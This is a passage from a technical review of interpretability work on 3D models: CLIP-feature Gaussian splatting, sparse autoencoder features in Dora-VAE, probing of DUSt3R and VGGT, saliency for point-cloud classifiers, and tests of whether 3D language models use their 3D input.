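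Here $w_{ij}$ is the sum of the contributions of Gaussian $i$ to all pixels of region $j$, across all photographs. The method rescales the average to length 1 and compresses it with a codebook learned from a large image dataset, so it doesn't need a new codebook for each scene. It reached 43.6 per cent on the same selection task. OpenGaussian, which also searches the Gaussians directly but has to learn a codebook for each scene, reached 43.1 per cent.

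### One point in four views

Yin, Zhan and colleagues (2025) show in *Semantic Consistent Language Gaussian Splatting for Point-Level Open-vocabulary Querying* that photographs may disagree about a point, although averaging assumes that they broadly agree. SAM divides each photograph into regions separately and can draw those regions differently. In one of their scenes, the vectors for the same red bag therefore vary from photograph to photograph.

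Suppose a point on a mug appears in four photographs. In a simplified shared space, "mug" is at (1, 0) and "kettle" at (0, 1). In three photographs, the mug's region gets the vector (0.8, 0.6). In the fourth, the segmentation model merges the mug with a kettle beside it, and the region gets (0, 1). The table shows the point's cosine similarity to each word.

| Vector | "mug" | "kettle" |
|---|---|---|
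| Each of the three good views | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The misleading view | 0 | 1 |
| Plain average of all four | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Weighted average, misleading view has 10 per cent of the pixels | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Weighted average, misleading view has 50 per cent of the pixels | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Three of the four views score higher for "mug", so a majority vote would choose it, but the plain average favours "kettle" because the misleading view has a wider margin. Averaging works better when the good views also have wide margins. If the good views were at (0.96, 0.28), the plain average would score 0.84 for "mug" and 0.54 for "kettle".

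Weighting by pixels helps if the misleading view is small or distant, but hurts if it is a close-up. Yin and colleagues use such weights because small regions often have noisier vectors. They also track each region through the sequence of photographs with SAM2, a newer version of SAM, and give it the same averaged vector in every photograph. Together with a new search method, this raised mIoU over the previous best method by 4.2 points on LERF's scenes and by 20.4 points on the 3D-OVS dataset. The search first picks the region whose average vector is closest to the query, then finds Gaussians that resemble it. The first step always picks a region, even if nothing in the scene fits the query.

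The averaged vector also hides the disagreement between views. In the example, the plain average has length 0.92, while four identical views would give length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Dr. Splat does, removes this difference. The heat map then looks the same as if all four photographs had shown something between a mug and a kettle.

### How the comparison changes the map

Even with fixed vectors, the heat map depends on how the software compares them with the query. CLIP's raw similarities are hard to interpret alone, so many methods use a score from LERF that compares the query with general words. Kim and colleagues give it as

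$$\min_i \frac{e^{f\cdot q}}{e^{f\cdot c_i}},$$

where $f$ is the vector in the scene, $q$ the query's text vector, and $c_i$ the text vectors of "object", "things", "stuff" and "texture". If a point has a similarity of 0.28 to "mug" and at most 0.25 to the general words, it scores $e^{0.03}$, or about 1.03. A score above 1 means that the query fits better than any of the four general words. Replacing those words would therefore change the map without any change in the scene.

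Engel, Rajeh and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation*, took stored vectors from seven methods and changed only how they were compared with text, to test how much the comparison matters. In many scenes, the stored vectors share a strong common direction, so different objects have similar vectors. In twelve scenes from one dataset, a single direction accounted for an average of 77 per cent of the vectors' total squared length. The researchers subtract part of this shared direction, adjust the text vectors using 45 general words, and group points with similar vectors before labelling them.

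On LERF's scenes, the new comparison raised the mIoU of vectors from the method SFS from 49.1 to 65.7 per cent, but barely changed that of vectors from another method, VALA, which went from 59.8 to 59.7. VALA therefore led SFS by about 11 points with the ordinary comparison and trailed it by 6 with the new one, so a ranking of such methods partly reflects how well each one's vectors suit the comparison. When the researchers searched for one object at a time, the new comparison raised VALA's score from 21.3 to 54.2 per cent.

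Engel and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the requested class names and on the general words. If a user's list of classes lacks "stool", the method may label a stool as a "chair". A single query instead requires a threshold, which the researchers chose using other scenes. They searched only for objects that were present, so they didn't test whether the method returns nothing when an object is absent.

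Queries about spatial relations, such as "the mug behind the kettle", are probably harder still. CLIP's text vectors retain little information about these relations. LangSplat also hides everything outside a region before passing it to CLIP, so the image vector for the mug contains nothing about the kettle. "Behind" depends on where the viewer stands, but the vector stored for a point is the same for every viewpoint. A heat map for this query would probably highlight both objects, or every mug in the scene. Some of Mosaic3D's training descriptions mention spatial relations, but its segmentation benchmarks use class names, so high scores on them don't show that it can handle such queries.

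### What the heat map explains

For scenes with projected features, the heat map shows how CLIP represents the photographs. If "mug" highlights a kettle, probably either CLIP gave some pictures of the kettle a vector close to "mug", or the averaging mixed in vectors from a neighbouring mug. No 3D network recognised either object. LERF's radiance field is a neural network, but it only learned to reproduce CLIP's vectors at each place. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes inherit CLIP's biases. Someone could use such a map to study CLIP, but the vectors for each photograph would be better evidence than their average because they would show which view caused a mistake.

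With PatchAlign3D or Mosaic3D, the map describes the output of a 3D network. PatchAlign3D's encoder receives only coordinates, so when a patch matches "leg", the match must come from them. Like a linear probe, the match shows that the output contains this information. It doesn't show whether the encoder relied on the leg's thin shape, its position under a seat or the overall shape of a chair. Removing the seat's points and checking whether the remaining patches still match "leg" would help to tell these apart. The Mosaic3D maps, which Lee and colleagues call "attention visualization", show the similarity between the encoder's output and a text, not the weights of any attention layer.

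Researchers could split PatchAlign3D's patch vectors by attention head, as they do with CLIP's image vector, because its encoder is a standard transformer followed by a linear map into the text space. They could then compare each head's contribution with part names, remove the heads that seem to describe legs, and check whether the model still finds legs. The same split would not apply directly to Mosaic3D's convolutional encoder.

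## What has been found inside 3D networks

Besides matching the outputs of 3D encoders with text, researchers have studied the steps inside shape autoencoders, point-cloud classifiers, and networks that reconstruct scenes from photographs. They mostly report their findings as coloured points, reconstructed surfaces and error curves. They rarely use words, and where they have given single features verbal labels, nobody has tested those labels in the ways described for images.

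### Sparse features of a shape autoencoder

*Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains sparse autoencoders on Dora-VAE, a 3D autoencoder, and describes this as the first use of sparse autoencoders on 3D data. Dora-VAE samples points on an object's surface and selects 4,096 that are well spread out. It uses attention to give each selected point a vector that also contains information about the other points. A decoder then uses these vectors to predict which locations in space are inside the object.

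The researchers encoded about 53,000 models from Objaverse, a large collection of 3D objects, which gave 217 million vectors of 64 numbers each. Their main SAE has 512 features, with eight active per vector on average. Each vector belongs to a known point, so they could display a feature by colouring every point by the feature's strength there.

Most features turned out to mark positions. The coloured points form stripes at certain places along one axis, even in very different objects. Each of these features seems to be either on or off, depending on whether the point lies in a particular region. Miao and colleagues had expected something simpler, since three features that rise smoothly along the three axes could store any position.

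To check that the decoder uses these features, the researchers gradually removed one feature at a time, subtracting a growing share of its contribution from every vector until none remained. As they removed feature 313, which is active mainly at the positive end of the z-axis, pieces of the object disappeared from that end and appeared nearer the middle. The pieces emerged in their final position rather than sliding there. The researchers also replaced feature 363 with feature 426, which marks a different region of the y-axis, and a cobblestone path rose to the new height and kept its shape. These are selected examples, but they show that the features can determine where the decoder puts things.

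### What the ablation curves show

For a broader test, Miao and colleagues removed 16 features from each object, one at a time, for a total of 848,000 ablations. They measured the reconstruction error at 21 values of $t$ and rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1. Most curves were S-shaped, meaning that the error changed little at first, rose rapidly and then changed little again. A straight line would have meant that the error grew in proportion to the amount removed. The rise was sharper for features whose removal caused more damage. In these high-impact ablations, the error usually reached half of its final value near $t = 0.5$, while in low-impact ones it tended to do so either earlier or later, depending on the feature.

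The researchers conclude that Dora-VAE stores information in discrete states. They speculate that the low-impact features are off-centre because the network shifts interference between overlapping features onto the less important ones.

The S-shaped curves are weaker evidence for discrete states than they seem, because the decoder alone could produce them. If a place counts as solid while a feature's strength is above 0.5, and the strength falls smoothly from 1 to 0, the place stays solid until $t = 0.5$ and then becomes empty. The error therefore jumps even though the feature can take any value. A histogram of each feature's strengths across all points would be a more direct test, since a feature with two states should have two separate peaks.

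The stripes may also come partly from the method, because limiting an SAE to a few features per vector encourages it to divide a continuous position into bins. Miao and colleagues trained ten SAEs on different parts of the data and measured how similar their features were after alignment. With eight active features, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.42 for SAEs with 256 features to 0.30 with 512 and 0.21 with 1,024. The researchers suspect that the same space can be divided in many ways. If so, the boundaries of a region depend on the SAE's training run as well as on Dora-VAE.

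### The labels in the appendix

Miao and colleagues present their main results as pictures and curves, but an appendix gives short labels to 18 randomly chosen features. They call these labels their qualitative impressions.

| Kind of label | Number of features |
|---|---|
| Position along an axis | 9 |
| Smoothness of a surface facing a certain way | 4 |
| Edges | 2 |
| "Unknown" | 3 |

None of the labels names an object or a part such as a wheel. Six features share the label "z-axis encoding" although they can mark different regions, so a reader could not use it to predict which points activate which feature. The label leaves out that feature 313 is also active in a small region at the negative end of the axis. A range of coordinates would describe a feature better than a phrase, and would be easy to score because the position of every point is known.

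The ablations support the idea that many features encode position. They don't test the labels "smoothness" and "edge", which would require changing an object's surface and checking whether the feature responds. Some ablations in the appendix had little or no visible effect, which the researchers attribute to redundancy in the decoder.

### Layers of 3D generators

Work on 3D generators has described whole layers or stages more than single features. In *Vitality-Aware Compression for Efficient Image-to-Shape Diffusion Transformers*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from generators that turn a picture into a shape. They compared the new shape with the original using the Earth Mover's Distance, which pairs points on the two shapes one to one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible.

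In the generator Step1X-3D, most layers hardly mattered on 210 test images. Some of the important layers keep the picture's tokens and the shape's tokens in separate streams, and removing one of these distorted or rotated the shape. The other important layers come later and process both kinds of token together, and removing one of these reduced fine detail or added artefacts. Hunyuan3D 2.0 also had many unimportant layers, though they differed less from the important ones.

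The distance depends on an object's orientation as well as its shape, so a perfect chair that faces the wrong way gets a large distance. A layer with a high score may therefore set the orientation and have little effect on the shape. The researchers wanted to make the models smaller, so they did not need to separate the two effects or describe what each layer does.

TRELLIS is designed to split generation between two models. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), the first generates a coarse grid that fixes the overall geometry, and changes to the second mostly affect texture. "Overall shape" and "texture" are therefore reasonable descriptions of the two models, but not of any individual unit inside them.

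### Watching geometry form in DUSt3R

DUSt3R takes two photographs of a scene and predicts a pointmap for each, which gives the 3D position of every pixel in the first camera's coordinates. A shared ViT encodes both photographs, then two decoders process one each and exchange information through cross-attention. In *Understanding multi-view transformers*, Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025) studied a version of DUSt3R for small images. They trained probes to predict pointmaps from the tokens after every self-attention, cross-attention and MLP step in the decoders.

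Each probe is a five-layer MLP that receives one patch token at a time. Because it cannot compare patches, it can only predict a patch's place in the scene from information already in that token. The researchers trained the probes on 100,000 rendered images of indoor scenes and displayed the results for successive layers as a sequence of 3D pictures.

The first photograph's geometry is already good at the encoder's output, but the second photograph's patches start in the wrong place and move towards the right one over the decoder's 12 blocks. For two overlapping views of a hydrant, the rotation was correct after the first block, and later blocks adjusted scale and position. For chairs photographed from nearly opposite sides, the correct arrangement took several blocks to appear.

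Cross-attention mainly moves patches that show something visible in both photographs, which distorts the shape of the second view. Self-attention then moves the remaining patches to follow them. Stary and colleagues measured this by aligning the second view with the true geometry at each step, so that only errors in its internal shape counted. Relative to the error at the decoder's input, the self-attention layers together removed 94%, while cross-attention added 11% and the MLPs added 7%.

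Many cross-attention heads match patches between the photographs, including five of the twelve heads in the first decoder layer. Early matches are often between things that look alike, such as two different armrests, and later ones are between views of the same physical point. The share of correct matches rose from 40 per cent at the start to over 60 per cent after six blocks.

The researchers also tested whether the decoder relies on a shared record of the camera's position. In the second block, four heads attend to the same few patches whatever the query, so those patches could hold such a record. Blocking this attention did not affect how accurately DUSt3R estimated the relative position. This rules out one likely place for the record, but the information could be stored elsewhere.

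Linear probes gave less clear pointmaps than the five-layer MLP probes, so the MLPs themselves do part of the computation that turns a token into a position. The pointmaps therefore show what a fairly powerful probe can recover at each depth, which may be more than the next layer uses.

### Matching points in VGGT

VGGT extends this approach to many photographs. It has 24 pairs of attention layers, in which one layer handles attention within photographs and the other handles attention across them. *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) compares VGGT with DUSt3R and Depth Anything 3, another network of this type, to test whether these networks use the rules that relate two views of a scene.

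Suppose two cameras stand side by side at the same height and face the same way. A lamp at height $v_1$ in the first photograph must appear at the same height $v_2$ in the second, although it can shift sideways. For any two cameras, the fundamental matrix $F$ expresses such a rule as

$$x_2^{\top} F\, x_1 = 0,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the positions of the same point in the two photographs, each written as $(u, v, 1)$. For the side-by-side cameras, the left-hand side is simply $v_1 - v_2$.

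Small probes could recover $F$ from all three networks. In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probes' error dropped suddenly around layers 12 to 14. In DUSt3R, the information was present from the early decoder blocks. VGGT learns to output the camera properties that determine $F$, so it is not surprising that a probe can find $F$ somewhere in the network. The depth at which $F$ appears is more informative, because the heads that match corresponding patches most strongly are in layers 10 to 16, a range that starts just before the drop.

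Bratulić and colleagues then switched off attention in the heads that matched points best and calculated the error from each network's predicted cameras. In VGGT, disabling four heads in one layer caused a large error, while disabling attention in random early or late layers had little effect. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but comparing them with other heads in the same middle layers would show more clearly whether point matching is the reason. The researchers acknowledge that the heads may also do other things.

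"Finds the same point in the other photograph" is probably the clearest description anyone has given of a unit in these networks, but "finds where the same point is or should be" would be more accurate. When the researchers covered a patch and its neighbours in one photograph, about half of the heads that had matched that patch still attended to the right place. With the point hidden, those heads must rely on its surroundings or on what VGGT learned in training.

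Other studies add detail about VGGT's layers:

- *Block-Sparse Global Attention for Efficient Multi-View Geometry Transformers* (2025) finds that attention across photographs concentrates on a small set of token pairs, much like a list of matching points.
- *RegimeVGGT* (2026) probes each layer for depth, surface direction, pointmaps and camera position. It compares the results with those of a probe that receives only simple image cues, a useful control for claims about geometry.
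- *What VGGT Knows About Overlap* (2026) trains a predictor on VGGT's features to judge whether two photographs show any of the same surfaces. The predictor draws on late layers, and relies on layer 17 to reject pairs that don't overlap. As with any probe, VGGT itself may not use layer 17 in this way.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) compared VGGT with more than 300 people. Each trial showed two views of one object and one view of another, and the task was to find the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, VGGT scored 0.83 and people 0.79, while VGGT's image encoder, DINOv2, scored 0.29. People also took longer on trials where VGGT's answer settled in a later layer. The correlation was 0.80 across groups of trials, but 0.16 after accounting for VGGT's confidence. The layer at which an answer settles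 is a rough measure of difficulty, and doesn't show which property of the shape decided the answer.

### The points that a classifier relies on

For point-cloud classifiers, the usual explanation is a set of important points. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InfoCons*, train a small attention network to find them. It receives the classifier's intermediate features $f$ and produces a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1. The classifier then continues with

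$$\hat{f} = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot \varepsilon,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with the same mean and spread as the features. Training rewards a correct classification and penalises the amount of information that gets through. A point keeps a high score only if replacing its features with noise would hurt the prediction.

In one example, the classifier DGCNN labelled a plant as a flower pot, and the highlighted points lay on the pot. This explanation is a coloured shape, so a person has to recognise the pot and name it.

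The main test is to remove the highest-scoring points and measure how far accuracy falls. The table shows DGCNN's accuracy on ModelNet40, a set of computer-made objects in 40 classes, after removing 500 of each object's 1,024 points. With all the points, its accuracy is about 92 per cent.

| Method | How it scores points | Accuracy after removal, per cent | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCSAM, 20 rounds | gradients | 79.9 | 0.85 |
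| Critical Points++ | average feature strength | 75.1 | 0.01 |
| InfoCons, one round | learned mask | 73.5 | 0.01 |
| InfoCons, 20 rounds | learned mask | 63.7 | 0.29 |
| LIME3D, 1,000 trials | removing points and observing the output | 45.2 | 4.54 |

LIME3D does best by a wide margin, but Li and colleagues argue that its points are harder to interpret. They also caution that a large drop may occur because removing points from certain places produces a shape unlike anything in the training data. Point-cloud networks can behave oddly on such inputs. When all 1,024 points lie in the same place, the early classifier PointNet identifies them as a guitar with 99.2 per cent certainty.

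*Interpreting Hidden Semantics in the Intermediate Layers of 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to naming what a layer responds to. The method passes the predicted class's score back through the network and divides it among the neurons that contributed. In PointNet++, a successor to PointNet, earlier layers highlighted flat surfaces such as a table top, and deeper ones highlighted parts such as a chair's seat or leg. The researchers compared the highlighted points with labelled parts using intersection over union, as Network Dissection does with images. This score could be used to attach the word "leg" to a region, but it would measure only how well the region matches the labelled part, and the only words available would be the names of labelled parts.

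### Why geometric features are hard to name

Methods for images depend on huge numbers of captioned photographs. Text for 3D data is scarcer, and much of it describes pictures of the data, as Mosaic3D's region descriptions and PatchAlign3D's part names do. A caption written from a rendering may mention a box's red lid but not the thickness of its walls. PatchAlign3D's encoder receives no colour information, so an object's redness cannot affect its features. The word "red" could still fit a feature that responds to the shape of fire extinguishers if they made up most of the red objects in the collection.

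Many geometric properties also lack a short name. The curvature of a surface at a point takes two numbers, because a surface can curve upwards in one direction and downwards in another, as a saddle does. A camera's pose takes six, three for position and three for orientation. A head that matches points between two photographs encodes a relation that no noun describes. Stary and colleagues give a similar reason for not using SAEs on DUSt3R. They wanted to recover explicit spatial geometry, which a pointmap shows directly, whereas SAEs separate discrete concepts.

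A precise description can still refer to a quantity that the network represents poorly. Stary and colleagues trained a probe to predict depth in absolute units from DUSt3R's last block, and it scored 0.80 on a standard accuracy measure. Depth taken from the pointmap probe, which ignores overall scale, scored 0.98. A label such as "twice as far as the wall" might therefore be accurate, while "two metres away" would describe absolute depth, which DUSt3R represents poorly.

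Words such as "top" and "right-facing" depend on the orientation in which an object is stored or on where the viewer stands. Mapping a 3D network's features to CLIP with an aligner would not resolve this ambiguity, because CLIP's text vectors contain little information about spatial relations.

### How a naming experiment could work

The following steps are an inference from the methods for images, with Dora-VAE's sparse features as the example:

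1. Train several SAEs with different starting values, and keep the features that reappear. Train others on an untrained Dora-VAE and on the raw coordinates of the points, to find out which features appear without any learning about shape.
2. Calculate the position, surface direction, curvature and distance to the nearest edge for every point, and add part labels where they exist. Let a program or a language model propose descriptions from these measurements as well as from renderings, and allow rules with numbers, such as "in the top tenth of the object".
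3. Score the fit on new objects with correlation or intersection over union. Include wrong descriptions that are nearly right, such as "flat" for "smooth".
4. Change one property of an object at a time, and check whether the feature responds as the description predicts.
5. Remove or strengthen the feature at several strengths, having predicted from its description which part of the shape will change. Compare the result with the effect of random features that are active equally often.
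6. Rebuild the objects from the described features alone, and measure how much of the shape is missing.

The fourth step matters most for features that mark positions, because objects in a collection often stand upright. If a feature is active along the top of a chair's back, for example, three descriptions fit it equally well, but two edits can distinguish them.

| Edit | "Top of the object" | "Sharp upper edge" | "Chair back" |
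|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the chair upside down | moves to the ends of the legs | moves to the edges at the ends of the legs | stays on the back |
| Round off the edge of the back | stays active | stops | stays active |

Such edits can be cleaner than edits to photographs, because software can rotate a shape exactly, without an image generator that could introduce faults. But an upside-down chair may be unlike the objects Dora-VAE was trained on. The experiment should therefore also check that Dora-VAE can still reconstruct the edited chair, because a feature's response would be hard to interpret if it can't.

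## 3D language models that describe what they are given

PatchAlign3D and Mosaic3D compare 3D data with words they are given, while other 3D models generate sentences. Given a scan of a mug, such a model might describe the mug's wide handle or answer a question about the mug. The output describes the mug, but readers can easily mistake it for an explanation of how the model recognised the mug.

### From points to sentences

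Lobo and colleagues trace the usual design to two models, PointLLM and ShapeLLM. *SAR3D* (2024) describes PointLLM as three parts in a row. A pretrained encoder $E$, such as Point-BERT, turns a point cloud $P$ into vectors. A projector $R$, the counterpart of the connector in image models such as LLaVA, converts these into tokens for a language model, which writes its answer one token at a time:

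$$Z_p = R(E(P)), \qquad z_i = \mathrm{LLM}(Z_p, Z_t, z_{<i}).$$

Here $Z_t$ contains the tokens of the user's question and $z_{<i}$ contains the answer so far. The first stage of training changes only the projector, which learns to convert the encoder's output into a form the fixed language model can use.

Models for whole rooms vary this design. LEO, Chat-Scene and Chat-3D divide the room into objects and give the language model one token per object. 3D-LLM builds its 3D features from photographs taken from several angles, so much of its information comes from an image model.

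*P³-VLM* (October 2026) works with either of two encoders. With SceneSplat, which encodes 3D Gaussians as vectors aligned with language, it scored 31.9 per cent on ScanQA, a set of questions about scanned rooms. With Sonata, a point-cloud encoder trained without text, it scored 30.5 per cent but was better at describing the object at a marked point. *Qwen-3D* (2026) adds 3D positions to the attention of an ordinary vision-language model and has no point encoder.

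### Answers that don't depend on the room

Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models*, compared the objects that two models mentioned with those actually in the scene. Only 36 per cent of the objects LL3DA mentioned were present, and only 23 per cent of those 3D-LLM mentioned. LL3DA mentioned 17 per cent of the objects present, and 3D-LLM mentioned 8 per cent. Both models tended to invent objects that are common in the dataset, though this is hard to measure for the most common ones. Floors, for example, appear in 1,506 of the 1,513 scenes, so only seven scenes could reveal an invented floor.

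The researchers then asked each question about the original room and about a random other one. They counted a hallucination when the two answers, $a_i$ and $a'_i$, were nearly the same:

$$\mathrm{HR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{ROUGE}(a_i, a'_i) > 0.66\right],$$

where ROUGE measures the overlap in wording.

| Question about | LL3DA, same answer, per cent | 3D-LLM, same answer, per cent |
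|---|---|---|
| Direction | 33.2 | 30.4 |
| Shape | 49.5 | 46.4 |
| Colour | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| Size | 74.3 | 51.4 |

These rates probably overstate the problem, because the same answer can be right in both rooms. Many tables are brown, for instance. In a second test, where identical answers are less likely to be right, the researchers asked opposite questions about one room, such as what is to the left of the table and what is to the right. LL3DA gave the same answer to both in 56 per cent of cases and 3D-LLM in 52 per cent. A few of these answers may be correct, since a table can have a chair on each side.

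Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) extended such tests to newer models in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?* They trained "blind" versions of LEO and Chat-Scene on questions and answers alone, without 3D input. On ScanQA, blind LEO scored 33.0 per cent and ordinary LEO 32.3. On SQA3D, where each question also states where the observer stands, blind LEO scored 50.6 and ordinary LEO 52.2. The gap was wider for Chat-Scene, at 51.4 compared with 57.2. Blind LEO also scored higher on ScanQA than *P³-VLM*, although the scoring may differ in detail. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence that a model uses the 3D input.

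Two models can reach the same score in different ways, so this doesn't show that ordinary LEO ignores the room. Ma and colleagues tested that more directly by removing the 3D input from the trained model. Its score on SQA3D fell from 52.2 to 43.3 per cent, or from 49.4 to 32.4 per cent when only exact matches counted. LEO therefore uses the 3D input for some answers, but it keeps most of its accuracy without that input.

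The researchers then built a harder benchmark, Real-3DQA. They removed every SQA3D question that both the ordinary and the blind version of LEO, Chat-Scene or 3D-LLM answered correctly, along with those that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text. This left 1,485 of 3,519 questions. LEO's score fell to 19.1 per cent and Chat-Scene's to 22.1. The filtering itself causes part of this fall. If a model and its blind version each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, and 40 of these are the same, removing the 40 lowers the ordinary model's score from 50 per cent to 17 per cent (10 of 60). GPT4Scene's fall from 63.3 to 36.9 per cent is more informative, because that model wasn't used in the filtering.

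Another test changes which way the observer faces. Ma and colleagues took 750 questions and turned the observer by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, adjusting the correct answer each time, which gave four versions of each question. The table shows how often GPT4Scene, the best of five models, answered several of the four versions correctly. The last column shows the calculated results for a model with an independent 18.2 per cent chance of getting each version right.

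| Versions answered correctly | GPT4Scene, per cent | Independent answers, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| At least two | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| At least three | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| All four | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Ma and colleagues average the four percentages into a "Viewpoint Rotation Score", here 18.2. This average equals the share of all 3,000 questions answered correctly, so it doesn't measure consistency. The separate percentages do measure it, and they are close to what independent answers would produce. A correct answer from one viewpoint hardly raised GPT4Scene's chance of answering correctly from another, though it should have if the model worked from a stable layout of the room.

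Ma and colleagues also retrained LEO with more weight on answers that the blind model predicted poorly. This raised its score on Real-3DQA from 19.1 to 29.3 per cent and lowered its score on SQA3D from 52.2 to 48.2 per cent. So training seems to cause part of the problem. The retrained model gave more attention to its 3D tokens, which the researchers take as a sign that it relies on them more.

### One room as points, pictures and text

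These experiments do not show whether point clouds help more than other descriptions of the same room. *The Point, the Vision and the Text* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of model input made from the same recordings of scanned rooms: a point cloud, 64 video frames, and a text listing each object's category, location, size and appearance. A revised version includes models from 2026.

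The test, ScanReQA, is designed to prevent guessing from familiar combinations. If a lamp stands to the left of a bed, a model has to answer four questions: what is left of the bed, what is right of the lamp, where the lamp is relative to the bed, and where the bed is relative to the lamp. It gets credit only if all four answers are right.

| Input | Sets of four answered correctly, per cent |
|---|---|
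| Text | Gemini 3 Flash 4.6, GPT-5.4 4.0, Qwen3.7-Flash 4.0, DeepSeek-V4 3.4, Llama-3-8B 1.6 |
| Images | Gemini 3 Flash 9.2, GPT-5.4 7.3, Qwen3.5-Flash 7.3, Qwen3.5-27B 7.0, InternVL-26B 3.1, InternVL-8B 2.4, Llama-3-11B 2.3 |
| Images, fine-tuned models | GPT4Scene 12.2, Video-3D-LLM 10.3 |
| Point clouds with images or colours | LEO 11.2, Chat-Scene 8.4, 3D-LLM 5.7, LL3DA 5.3, Chat-3D 1.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 did about twice as well with images as with text. The point-cloud models had trained on 3D tasks, so the fairest comparison is with the fine-tuned image models. Of these, GPT4Scene did slightly better than LEO, the best point-cloud model, and Video-3D-LLM did slightly worse. On ScanQA's individual questions, point-cloud models averaged 33.8 per cent, image models without fine-tuning 31.4 and text models 24.3.

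The models also did worse on the reversed questions than on the originals. In a separate test, they had to choose an object's coordinates from several options. LEO scored 0.3 per cent, but 99.2 per cent of its responses had nothing to do with the question, so the test mainly shows that it could not handle the format.

Comparing different models doesn't separate the effect of the input from that of the model, so Zhang and colleagues also masked parts of the input to one model at a time. The next table gives the percentage of single ScanReQA questions answered correctly. The visual input is the colour of each point for LEO and LL3DA, and a set of image features for the other two.

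| Input that remains | LEO | LL3DA | Chat-Scene | 3D-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the room | 21.7 | 7.9 | 28.8 | 27.3 |
| Images or colours | 25.2 | 4.5 | 35.3 | 34.2 |
| Point cloud without them | 35.9 | 24.3 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Both | 43.5 | 24.1 | 36.9 | 35.2 |
| Text description instead | 31.5 | 19.3 | 47.3 | 14.1 |

LEO and LL3DA clearly depend on the geometry. For Chat-Scene and 3D-LLM, adding the point cloud to the images improves scores by at most 1.6 points, and Chat-Scene does best when it receives only text. A correct answer from Chat-Scene about a scanned room is therefore weak evidence that the point cloud mattered. The models may handle incomplete input badly, which would make the missing parts seem more important than they are.

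### What happens at the point tokens

To see how LEO uses its point tokens, Zhang and colleagues measured the attention from the answer to each token. They first shuffled the objects so that a token's position did not depend on its content. Attention still concentrated on the first few tokens, whatever objects they represented. Such tokens are known as attention sinks.

| LEO's accuracy, per cent | ScanQA | ScanReQA |
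|---|---|---|
| All point tokens | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Attention sinks masked | 31.8 | 28.4 |
| Tokens of the objects in question masked | 26.5 | 26.3 |

The starting scores are lower than in the previous experiment, so figures in this table can be compared only with each other. Masking the tokens that received the most attention did not hurt performance. This also weakens the evidence from Ma and colleagues' retrained models, because a model can attend more to 3D tokens without using them more.

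Masking the relevant objects lowered accuracy by only two to three points, so LEO kept about nine tenths of its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these objects' tokens are necessary for spatial reasoning. LEO may have guessed many of the answers, or other tokens may have held the same information, since a transformer relates LEO's object vectors to one another before they reach the language model. Masking the same number of random objects would show whether the small drop is specific to the relevant ones.

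The researchers also applied the logit lens, which decodes a vector inside a language model into its nearest output word. In the early and late layers, LEO's point tokens decoded to words for the object they came from. Two wrong answers suggest different ways to fail. In one, LEO attended to the right object, but its token decoded to the wrong words. In the other, the token decoded correctly, but LEO attended more to irrelevant objects. But the researchers chose these cases from questions where the relevant tokens received the most attention, and they don't report how often point tokens decode correctly.

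A correct word would also explain little about a spatial answer. If a token decodes to "chair", the model has probably identified the chair, but the word doesn't indicate where the chair is. The experiment did not test whether replacing the "chair" information changes the answer.

### Changing the description until the choice changes

With another kind of model, researchers can intervene on the language instead of the points. Preintner, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are You Wrong?*, studied models that receive two 3D objects and a description, and have to pick the object described. The descriptions come from ShapeTalk, a dataset of 536,000 statements about the shapes of objects. When a model picks the wrong object, the method looks for a similar description that would have led it to the right one:

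1. Replace one content word to make a new description, and repeat this until there are 20 versions. In the best variant, a small language model proposes words that fit the sentence.
2. Score each version by whether it corrects the choice and how similar it is to the original.
3. Combine parts of the best versions, sometimes replace another word, and repeat for 30 rounds.

With $p$ for the probability that the model gives the right object, and $u$ and $u'$ for the sentence vectors of the old and new descriptions, the score is

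$$\min(2p, 1) - \mathbb{1}[p < 0.5] + \cos(u, u').$$

Suppose replacing "small" with "short" raises $p$ from 0.4 to 0.7, with a similarity of 0.9. The score is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Replacing "small" with "little" gives a similarity of 0.97 but raises $p$ only to 0.45, so the score is 0.9 − 1 + 0.97 = 0.87.

In their main example, the researchers found that the model tends to link "small" to an object's width relative to its height, and "short" to its height alone. In another case, the word "engines" failed where "propellers" worked. Users could learn from such examples how to phrase requests, and developers could look for words that the model misunderstands.

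Preintner and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 errors that three models had in common. The models differ in how they encode the objects.

| Encoder | Errors corrected, per cent | Corrected by random search, per cent | Rewrites judged dissimilar in meaning, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-cloud autoencoder | 100 | 99.1 | 50 |
| ResNet-101, from images | 97.8 | 94.5 | 61 |
| CLIP-type ViT-H/14, from images | 97.4 | 94.6 | 59 |

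With two objects to choose from and 620 attempts, almost any error can be reversed, so the high success rate is not impressive. GPT-4o-mini classified at least half of the rewrites as different in meaning from the original. In those cases, the model may have responded correctly to a different description. The most frequent replacement for the ViT model was "holds" for "has", which is unlikely to reveal anything about shape. A rewrite can also contain several changes, and only testing each one separately would show which mattered.

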